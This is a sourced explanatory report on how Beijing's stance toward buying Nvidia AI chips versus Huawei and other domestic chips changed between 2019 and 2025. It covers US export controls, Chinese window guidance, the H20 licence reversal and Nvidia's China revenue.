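# How China's stance on buying Nvidia versus domestic AI chips shifted, 2019–2025

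## What was Beijing's position on foreign AI chips between 2019 and 2022?

In 2019, the Chinese government let companies buy as many of Nvidia's AI chips as they wanted. By late 2025, it was discouraging those purchases, and in some cases blocking them, in favour of chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The change came late in this period. Between 2019 and 2022, Beijing spent heavily on domestic chipmaking and reportedly told state offices to stop using foreign computers, but there is no known instruction from those years telling private companies to avoid Nvidia.

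### The chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that AI models need, both in training (building a model from data) and in inference (running the finished model for users). The American company Nvidia makes the dominant ones, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, which also requires many small calculations at once.

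Nvidia's lead comes from its software platform, CUDA, as well as its hardware. Programmers wrote most AI code for CUDA, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its software. In April 2020 China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators at 95 to 100 percent, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020).

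The main Chinese alternative was Ascend, the AI chip line of the telecoms equipment maker Huawei. When it launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, Huawei (2019) called it the most powerful AI processor in the world and rated it at 256 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. Nvidia's A100, which followed in 2020, reached 312 trillion. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, found that the 910 reached about 90 percent of the A100's score on one standard training test when both systems used 512 chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the 910 was similar to the A100 on paper but fell short in practice. It was still a serious product, and Huawei had its own software framework, MindSpore, to go with it. Its weak point was that Huawei designed the chip but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make it.

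### How Huawei lost its factory

Huawei was already under American sanctions when it launched the 910. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates, including its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which American technology may be exported only with a licence. The department cited an indictment that accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required suppliers to get a licence for every item that US export rules covered, and officials were to presume that applications should be denied.

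The early American export controls on Huawei did less damage than their supporters in Washington had hoped. In *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021), Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's technology industry at City University of Hong Kong, explained that the controls covered software and American-made hardware but mostly missed chips from foreign factories. An American firm such as Qualcomm could design a chip in the United States, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and legally sell it to Huawei. TSMC could also keep making chips that Huawei had already designed.

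Huawei's immediate risk was losing its design software. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn an idea for a chip into the code a factory uses to make it, and three suppliers with mostly American technology held about 73 percent of the world market. Huawei could no longer legally use those tools once its current licences ran out. But it could keep ordering chips it had already designed, so Fuller estimated the real harm was about two years away.

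Washington then closed the gap in two steps:

- On 15 May 2020 it extended its rules to foreign factories. From then on, a factory that used certain American equipment needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips of Huawei's design. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* gave factories 120 days to ship anything already in production.
- On 17 August 2020 it dealt with chips that Huawei might buy from other designers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* put foreign-made chips on the same footing as American ones if their makers had used US software or technology.

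TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, which ended production of the Ascend 910. Huawei had rushed in orders beforehand, and Fuller estimated that its stocks of some chips might last eighteen months. But TechInsights reported that Huawei could no longer supply systems built on the 910, and that customers could only rent its computing power through Huawei's cloud service. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the successor, the 910B. CSET found no mention of the 910B in technical documents before October 2022 and doubted that Huawei was marketing it to outsiders before 2023. The leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia was therefore barely for sale for two years or more, and most companies would have had little to switch to even if Beijing had wanted them to stop buying Nvidia chips.

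### What Beijing did instead

Beijing's largest response was to put more money into the chip industry through the "Big Fund", a state-backed investment fund. The fund's first round, in 2014, raised 138.7 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2024). The second was legally created on 22 October 2019 with 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion), according to DigiTimes. The money came from the finance ministry, state-owned firms and local governments, TechNode (2019) reported. Equipment and materials had received just 4.2 percent of the first round. Fuller describes plans to spend far more on them from the second, along with an investment in one Chinese design software (EDA) firm twenty times as large as the fund's earlier stake in another. Equipment and design software were the two things the United States was denying Huawei.

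Fortune's *China Could Replace 20 Million Computers in 3 Years*, a Bloomberg story from December 2019, relayed a Financial Times report that the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered state offices and public institutions to move away from foreign hardware and software. The order is known only at second hand. The brokerage China Securities expected these bodies to replace 30 percent of the hardware in 2020, 50 percent in 2021 and the last 20 percent in 2022. Finance, energy and telecoms were to begin trials of domestic products, and the trials might last years. The plan does not mention private AI companies, and the story lists Nvidia's chips among the products that were particularly hard to replace.

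In July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8, its main policy statement on chips in this period. Under it, the most advanced chip factories paid no corporate income tax for up to ten years, and firms in design, equipment, materials and design software got shorter relief. The document also exempted most chip companies from most import duties, which made foreign goods cheaper for them. The long-term aim was still self-reliance. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, points out in *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that the document describes foreign equipment as something China must import "temporarily".

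The five-year plan for 2021–2025 followed the same line. Glenn Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, lists its specific aims for chips, which all concern production: breakthroughs in design tools, equipment and materials, memory, and some newer kinds of semiconductor. An earlier plan, Made in China 2025, had set self-sufficiency targets of 40 percent of the chips China used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. One industry estimate that Tiffert cites put the share made by Chinese-owned firms at about 6 percent in 2020, and officials had by then stopped talking about the targets.

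### Did anyone tell private companies to avoid Nvidia?

The closest thing to such an instruction appears in *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, a 2021 article in American Affairs. It describes a five-year project for "secure and controllable" supply chains, which Beijing began after a meeting in April 2018. Under the project, officials were pressing companies, "particularly large state-owned telecommunications companies", to phase out American chips. That wording could include private firms, but the article names none as a target, and the substitutes it discusses are central processors and operating systems, which are used in ordinary servers and office machines. It adds that Chinese companies in competitive global markets preferred the best technology from any country when left to choose for themselves.

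A decision by SAMR, China's market regulator, suggests the opposite. In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, which makes the networking equipment that connects chips in data centres, and the deal needed Chinese approval. SAMR took almost a year and then, on 16 April 2020, approved it on condition that Nvidia keep supplying its GPUs on fair and non-discriminatory terms and let customers buy and stockpile them for up to a year. The law firm Akin Gump had never seen SAMR impose a stockpiling condition before, and believed the regulator had future American export restrictions in mind.

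The lawyers inferred the motive, and Caixin Global (2020) noted that two of the seven conditions were confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure of the full terms. But a government that wanted its companies to stop using Nvidia's GPUs would probably not have negotiated their right to stockpile them. CSIS reports that Chinese technology companies were building up stocks of chips and chipmaking equipment well beyond their current needs, with substantial government funding.

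Between 2019 and 2022, Beijing's position was to build a domestic chip industry as fast as possible and keep buying foreign chips until that industry was ready. The United States was the first to limit the trade in Nvidia's best chips, with a licence requirement in late August 2022 and broader controls that October.

### ZTE or Huawei?

According to Allen, Beijing decided in April 2018, a year before the Huawei listing, that it had to free itself of American chips. That month the United States cut off ZTE, a smaller rival of Huawei's, for breaking a settlement over its illegal sales to Iran. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and was close to bankruptcy within months, until President Trump rescued it at Xi Jinping's personal request.

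Allen offers three kinds of evidence. In July 2018, the science ministry's newspaper began publishing a list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, seven of them in semiconductors. Leaders' speeches also changed. That November, one senior science official told legislators that China must learn from the ZTE ban and avoid "repeating this disaster". Policy changed too, with the stockpiling, the renewal of the Big Fund and then Document No. 8.

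Fuller thinks the Huawei listing was the turning point. He argues that after ZTE, China neither retaliated in kind nor renewed its push to separate its chip industry from America's. The state put serious money into equipment and design tools only after May 2019.

The Big Fund's second round does little to support either man's case, though both cite it, because it was under way before either event. Firstpost reported on 21 April 2018 that the fund had closed a new round the month before, weeks ahead of the ZTE ban. That report was premature, since the industry ministry was still inviting foreign investors to join later in April, according to Shine. The South China Morning Post's *China completes second round of US$29 billion Big Fund* put the end of fundraising in July 2019. But the fund was already raising money in early 2018, so the round cannot have been a reaction to ZTE, let alone to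 Huawei. The choice of what to spend the money on may have been a reaction, and the dates of that choice favour Fuller's account.

The timing supports Allen's account of what leaders were thinking. Senior officials met in the week of the ZTE ban to discuss how to speed up chip development. Lawfare reported that on 21 April 2018 Xi set out a plan for "independent and innovative development" in technology. The "secure and controllable" project dates from the same month, so Fuller's claim that there was no renewed push after ZTE looks too strong. But Document No. 8 came more than two years after the ZTE ban and about ten weeks after the rule that cut Huawei off from its factory, so it is hard to attribute that document to ZTE alone.

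A later CSIS paper calls the ZTE and Huawei controls together a landmark for China's national security community, which seems a fair reading of the dates. But both men are describing a decision about what China should make, and neither 2018 nor 2019 was a turning point for who could buy Nvidia's chips.

### The agencies and the evidence

Four agencies recur in the rest of this report. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the chip industry and supervises the Big Fund. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, complained in October 2020 that companies had "blindly entered" chip projects and promised to work with banks on vetting them. SAMR, the competition authority, kept leverage over Nvidia through the Mellanox conditions, and announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken them, as Xinhua's *China launches further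 probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, becomes important only later.

What these agencies wanted has to be pieced together from three kinds of evidence, and they are not equally good for every purpose.

Official statements reliably record the position Beijing chose to take in public, but the absence of a statement proves little. According to CSIS, officials grew more secretive about industrial policy after Made in China 2025 provoked a backlash abroad. When Xi spoke of "self-reliance" in November 2018, state media cut the phrase from their international editions.

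Much of the pressure on companies took the form of window guidance, informal instructions from officials that are usually unpublished and without formal legal force. The public learns of it from journalists' anonymous sources. Such reports are somewhat reliable on the direction of policy, more so when several outlets confirm them separately, and much less reliable on numbers and scope. For example, in late April 2018 anonymous sources told Firstpost (2018) that the Big Fund's second round was nearing $19 billion, and that estimates of 150 to 200 billion yuan came from people who wanted to "make it sound scary". The round ended up with 204 billion yuan, above even the estimates they had dismissed.

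Purchase figures, such as sales and market shares, are the best evidence of what companies did but poor evidence of why they did it. A fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales might come from Chinese government pressure, a US ban, or customers having already stockpiled chips. A rise can also mislead. Chip executives told CSIS that they used the term "non-market demand" for their Chinese customers during the stockpiling years.

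## Why did Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia chips after the US controls of 2022 and 2023?

Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips because the weakened versions it could still sell them were easier to get and use than anything made in China, and because they expected Washington to ban those versions too. Beijing protested against the controls and by 2024 was privately discouraging purchases, but it did not stop them. Nvidia's yearly revenue from China and Hong Kong roughly tripled in the two years to January 2025.

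### Two rounds of controls and three weakened chips

On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also restricted the equipment Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips of their own. The rule on AI chips covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, and it matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once.

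Nvidia could comply with the 2022 controls by slowing its chips' interconnect, without reducing their processing power. It did this to the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Lennart Heim, a researcher cited by CSIS, estimated that the change reduced overall performance by less than 10 percent. Chinese companies could also legally import unmodified chips to a subsidiary in another country, such as India, and use them from China over the cloud.

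Washington closed both routes on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated, and dropped the interconnect test. As Rhodium Group's *All In* explains, a data-centre chip now needed a licence, which officials would presume to deny, if it met either of these conditions:

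- a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more, along with a "performance density" of 5.92 or more

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. The A800 had the same processing power, so it failed too. The density test was meant to stop companies from buying more, smaller chips and combining them.

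Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its capability for inference, according to Nikkei Asia. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the H20's weaker processor made it ill-suited to training large models, but its better memory made it very good for inference.

### How much did they buy?

With each new limit, Chinese companies learned to order early. By autumn 2023, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) had ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia was trying to ship some of them before new rules took effect in mid-November, but in late October the US government told the company that the rules applied immediately. The $5 billion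 is therefore a measure of demand, and many of the chips may never have arrived.

In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had been the first to order the H800 and had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. Toh reported in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that Lau expected the stock to last for at least "a couple of generations" of Tencent's AI model. The startup 01.AI had borrowed money from its founder's venture firm to build its own stockpile.

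The October 2023 rules reduced sales for a time. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that data-centre sales to China fell significantly between November 2023 and January 2024 because of the US licence requirements. Sales recovered once the H20 was available. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $5.5 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2025). That increase is partly due to a low starting point, since the new rules had reduced sales in the earlier quarter.

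The largest rush came in early 2025, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One of Nikkei Asia's sources valued these orders at more than $12 billion and thought that several billion dollars' worth arrived before Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April. This is consistent with Nvidia (2025), which reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April. Demand had jumped after January, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that many companies wanted to run for their own users. Tencent began building DeepSeek's technology into its WeChat app in February. But the three companies had started preparing for an H20 ban the year before. One technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the chip's strong performance was reason enough to buy it while it wasn't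 banned.

Nvidia has published its China revenue in two ways. It first counted sales by billing address, which understates Chinese demand if a Chinese company pays through, for example, an office in Singapore. It later recalculated the figures by the location of the customer's headquarters. Both measures include Hong Kong and cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming graphics cards.

| Financial year ending | China revenue by billing address | China revenue by headquarters |
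|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $5.8 billion | not published |
| January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |

Nvidia's sales to China grew between the last two years in the table, but its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of revenue by billing address fell from 17 to 13 percent. Some press accounts from these years refer to this falling share when they describe Nvidia's Chinese business as shrinking. By headquarters, the share fell only from 20 to 19 percent, but that measure is also imperfect because it includes chips that Chinese companies installed abroad.

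### What did Beijing say about the controls?

Beijing publicly objected to the United States refusing to sell chips, and its protests gave Chinese companies no reason to buy less from Nvidia. *Weathering the Storm* (Feng, 2023) recounts that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of using export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". China also filed a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. Feng expected little from it because Washington considers its export controls a matter of national security and outside the WTO's authority.

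China's harshest retaliation was against Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, rather than Nvidia. In spring 2023 the CAC, the internet and data-security regulator, reviewed Micron's products, and in May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Beijing therefore had the legal means to block purchases of American chips and was willing to use them. Before the ruling, CSIS estimated that $3.3 billion of Micron's annual sales were at risk and noted that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, could gain from a ban. Beijing probably chose Micron because Chinese buyers could get memory chips from those two companies but had no comparable supplier to replace Nvidia.

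Beijing also slowed or blocked mergers involving American chip companies and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which manufacturers need for chips and batteries. These measures made the controls more damaging to the United States and its allies, but did not stop Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia chips.

### Why did Beijing tolerate the purchases?

China could not make enough AI chips of its own. The US controls worsened this shortage by restricting Nvidia's Chinese rivals as well as its customers. Soon after the October 2022 rules took effect, TSMC suspended production of two Chinese-designed AI chips that could reportedly outperform Nvidia's A100, according to Feng. A year later, the US government put two leading Chinese designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, which threatened their access to foreign factories.

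That left Huawei's Ascend line, which had depended on SMIC since Huawei lost access to TSMC. Redesigning the chips for production in China set Huawei back two years, according to *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024). SMIC was using older equipment, which makes large chips especially expensive. Rhodium Group illustrates this with a silicon wafer that has 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 small phone chips, the defects ruin 20 and leave 97 percent usable. If it holds 66 chips the size of an A100, the same number of defects leaves only 46 usable, or 70 percent.

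Rhodium Group reports that sources inside the US government expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while others expected 700,000 or more, counting parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. Even the higher figure is below the one million Nvidia H20s that just three customers requested in early 2025. In September 2024, a source had already told Reuters that Huawei was delivering its Ascend 910B too slowly for ByteDance's needs.

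Software was another obstacle. Chinese developers had written their code for CUDA, which Rhodium Group judged far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. This mattered more for some tasks than for others. ByteDance reportedly used the 910B for inference, and Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that domestic chips could partly replace the H20 for small and midsize models. But Lee thought companies working with large models would struggle, and said many still trained them on H100s and H800s they had bought earlier.

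An early ban on Nvidia's chips would have left Chinese AI companies short of computing power just as they were trying to catch up with American ones. Chinese officials seem to have shared this concern. Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Daum's *China pressures firms to drop Nvidia AI chips*, said Beijing was avoiding an outright ban because it did not want to handicap its AI startups or raise tensions with the United States.

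Beijing may also have expected US policy to drive Chinese firms away from American chips. One American chip executive told CSIS in 2023 that Beijing did not need a policy against American chips, because Washington's actions had frightened Chinese firms enough to make them "avoid buying American unless they absolutely have to". Most of these firms still had to buy American chips for AI.

### The first signs of discouragement

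Pressure to buy Chinese products began with state-owned buyers and with products that were easier to replace. In 2023, China Telecom, one of the three state-owned telecom operators, chose Huawei-based machines for close to half of the AI servers in a large purchase. No published rule required this, but a state-owned company is less free than Alibaba to ignore the government's wishes. The purchase moved some demand to Huawei but did not affect the internet companies that were placing the largest orders with Nvidia.

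Carmakers came under pressure too. CSIS described a 2023 government campaign to make them use more domestic chips, when only 5 percent of the chips in Chinese cars were made in China. In early 2024 the industry ministry, MIIT, told electric-car makers such as BYD to favour Chinese suppliers.

On 27 September 2024 Bloomberg reported that regulators had extended this approach to AI chips. According to *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024), officials were discouraging companies from using the H20 but would still tolerate purchases of foreign chips. The instructions were window guidance, which has no formal legal force. Several agencies, including MIIT, issued them over a period of months and recommended suppliers such as Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. Investors responded by pushing shares in Cambricon and SMIC up 20 percent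 the following Monday, the most the Shanghai exchange allowed in a day.

Some of the companies ignored the advice. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg's report, described firms that kept stockpiling Nvidia chips ahead of the next expected American restrictions and also bought some Huawei chips to keep officials happy. Nvidia's revenue did not fall in the following months, so the guidance was not the de facto ban that Daum's story called it. The guidance may still have increased Huawei's sales, and Nvidia might have sold even more without it.

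On 2 December 2024 the United States further tightened its export controls, targeting chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day four Chinese industry associations, representing chipmakers, internet companies, carmakers and telecoms firms, warned that American chips were no longer safe or reliable and urged their members to be cautious about buying them. This was the most public call yet to avoid American suppliers, but the associations could not forbid their members to buy from them. Within months, three of China's largest internet companies were asking Nvidia for a year's supply of H20s.

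On 9 December 2024, China's competition authority, SAMR, opened an investigation into Nvidia for suspected violations of the antimonopoly law and the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. One question was whether Nvidia was discriminating unfairly against those customers by obeying American export controls. The investigation could lead to penalties for Nvidia, so it was a more serious legal threat than the associations' statement. But it did not restrict buyers, and the complaint about unfair supply implied that Chinese customers were entitled to Nvidia's products. The investigation began a week after the new American controls, which suggests that Beijing wanted something to bargain with.

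China came closest to a ban with energy-efficiency rules that its economic planning agency, the NDRC, introduced in 2024 for chips in new and renovated data centres. The rules compared a chip's computing performance with its electricity use and memory speed. Nvidia had cut the processing power of its H20 chip to comply with US export controls but kept its memory fast, so the chip was likely to score badly. Strict enforcement would have barred Chinese firms from buying it, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report from March 2025.

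Officials did not strictly enforce the rules. Sources told the Financial Times that H20 sales had not suffered, Quartz reported, even though the NDRC had advised companies such as Alibaba and Tencent against buying the chip. Nvidia still sought a meeting with the NDRC's chairman, Zheng Shanjie, and reportedly adjusted the H20 to meet the standard. Rhodium Group saw the rules as a sign that Beijing meant to shift the market towards Huawei in the long term. The rules also gave officials a legal basis for excluding the H20 whenever they decided that Chinese companies could manage without it.

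## Why did Beijing turn against the H20 after Washington allowed it again?

Beijing probably turned against the H20 mainly to keep a market open for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. American proposals to track exported chips, and a remark by the US commerce secretary that Chinese officials found insulting, help explain why Beijing acted in July 2025. Washington had effectively banned the H20 that April and agreed to allow it again three months later. By November, Chinese companies had bought only about $50 million worth under the new licences.

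### Washington bans the H20, then allows it

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that month that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials soon added that the requirement would last indefinitely. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reports that the requirement also covered the MI308, an equivalent chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

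Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In May, it reported that the final charge was $4.5 billion. It also could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of why they had banned the H20 and then allowed it again. The United States introduced the licence requirement on the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. According to Rhodium Group, officials claimed for the first time in July that the ban had always been a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted it in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be no such trade.

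In May the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. For about two months, Washington was blocking H20 sales to Chinese companies while also warning them not to use its main Chinese substitute. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing responded by restricting export licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world.

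Washington reversed course after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying for H20 licences again and that the White House had assured it of approval. On 15 July Lutnick explained on television that the United States would not sell China its best chips, or even its third-best, but wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

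Chinese companies still wanted the H20. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more from TSMC in late July because Chinese demand exceeded its existing stock.

Washington granted the first licences in August. US officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. The government had not published a regulation requiring this when Nvidia filed its quarterly report on 19 November.

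### What Beijing did between July and November

Beijing's measures varied in legal force, and officials announced only two of the main ones publicly.

| Date (2025) | Measure | Evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Guidance to stop ordering H20s | Anonymous sources | Informal |
| 31 July | CAC summons Nvidia | Official statement | Nvidia had to respond; no limit on buyers |
| 15 September | SAMR finds that Nvidia broke its merger conditions | Official statement | Preliminary legal finding; no limit on buyers |
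| Mid-September | Order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Anonymous sources | Informal |
| October | Stricter customs checks | Anonymous sources | Enforcement at the border |
| November | Domestic chips only in new state-funded data centres | Anonymous sources | Reportedly binding on those projects |
| By November | Cheaper power for users of domestic chips | Press reports | Voluntary incentive |

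The public warnings began on 21 July, when the Ministry of State Security posted on WeChat that foreign-made chips might contain "backdoors", hidden means of access built in deliberately. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Ten days later the CAC, China's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The CAC said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) repeated the allegation but added no technical evidence. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone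 access or control them remotely.

The CAC based the summons on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, each of which lets regulators call in a company when they find a significant security risk. Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not normally a penalty, and that the likely fine for a company was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was that the CAC would go on to a formal cybersecurity review, as it had with the memory-chip maker Micron in 2023.

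American politicians had proposed tracking chips, as the CAC said, but none of the proposals was yet law. In May, two House members had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Senator Tom Cotton had proposed that controlled AI chips be able to verify their location. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks.

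Three agencies were meanwhile pressing buyers in private, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Within a week of Lutnick's remark, the CAC cited security concerns and told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders. MIIT, the industry ministry, repeated the message, and the NDRC, the planning agency, then asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether. Several companies paused or reduced their orders.

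Sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) gave a milder account, saying that officials had discouraged a range of firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. In both reports, officials wanted companies to buy fewer H20s, but neither makes clear whether a private company could still buy them for ordinary commercial use.

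In September the pressure spread beyond the H20. On 13 September the Commerce Ministry opened investigations into American chip policy and into imports of American analog chips, a simpler kind of semiconductor. Two days later SAMR, the competition authority, announced a preliminary finding in a case it had opened the previous December, that Nvidia had broken the conditions of the Mellanox purchase. According to Nvidia, SAMR found that it had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US export controls required. At the same time, other Chinese agencies were telling those customers not to buy the Nvidia chips they could get.

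Later that week, the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened chip that Nvidia had made for China. The instruction was unpublished, and the Financial Times learned of it from anonymous sources, though Export Compliance Daily's *China’s US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* calls it a ban. It probably did the companies little harm. The risk-analysis firm RANE points to reports that they already doubted the chip was worth its price, and that Nvidia's cheaper RTX 5090, available on the black market, performed better in AI work.

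In October, news outlets citing anonymous sources reported stricter customs checks on Nvidia chips at Chinese ports. Nvidia did not mention these checks in its November filing, but it told investors that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products. This supports the reports of restrictions in general, and it is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in such a filing.

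The broadest measure emerged in November. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a Reuters report that Beijing had ordered all new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. The order excluded every foreign supplier from these projects, but it did not stop ByteDance or Alibaba from buying Nvidia chips for data centres they paid for themselves.

China also offered energy subsidies of up to 50 percent to companies that bought domestic chips, which need a lot of power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 can rival Nvidia's competing systems, but it uses five times as many chips and far more electricity. The NDRC's 2024 data-centre rules had counted against the H20 for poor energy efficiency, but the subsidies for domestic chips make it hard to believe that saving energy was ever the main reason for discouraging the H20.

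### What happened to Nvidia's sales?

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* records no H20 sales to Chinese customers between late April and late July 2025. This was mainly because of the American ban, which was in force for most of the period, rather than any action by Beijing. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China.

The following quarter is a better measure of Chinese policy. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress said that some Chinese customers now had licences but that Nvidia had shipped nothing to them. She thought Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s by late October if "geopolitical issues" eased.

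Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that large orders had "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. The licences covered only certain products and customers, so American policy may account for some of the shortfall. But Nvidia had buyers with permission to import the chip, and in July it had expected enough demand to order 300,000 more. Chinese pressure is the most likely reason for most of the shortfall.

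Nvidia kept some of its Chinese business. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from all products billed to customers in China was $2.8 billion in the quarter to July, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

In August Huang said there was a "real possibility" that Washington would let Nvidia sell China a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. By November Nvidia was telling investors it could not make a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve. It forecast no revenue from such chips in China for the next quarter.

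### Did Beijing fear that the chips could spy or shut down?

China officially cited security concerns about the H20. In *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, said that customers around the world might abandon Nvidia if its chips proved to have backdoors.

The fear was reasonable for future chips. Nvidia warned investors in November that a US requirement for tracking or throttling mechanisms could "introduce system vulnerabilities". Bloomberg reported that the guidance was strictest for government and security work, which also fits a real fear of espionage.

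The evidence about the H20 itself is much weaker. The CAC had published no proof of a backdoor, and the American bills proposed new features rather than describing existing ones. Officials may have sincerely wanted to keep the H20 out of ministries for security reasons, but those reasons explain less well why they also discouraged ordinary commercial purchases, or why China paid part of the electricity bill for companies that bought from Huawei.

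If security were the main reason, Beijing would also refuse a better American chip, at least for sensitive work, until Nvidia convinced the CAC that nobody could track it or turn it off remotely.

### Did Lutnick's remark cause the change?

Sources told the Financial Times that senior officials found Lutnick's comments "insulting" and that this led the agencies to act. The timing fits, since the CAC's guidance reportedly followed within a week. But Chinese officials had been discouraging H20 purchases since 2024, and the rule on state-funded data centres came four months after the comments. Offence may explain why the agencies acted in July, but it does not explain the later measures well. If it were the main reason, Beijing would probably accept a better chip offered without such comments.

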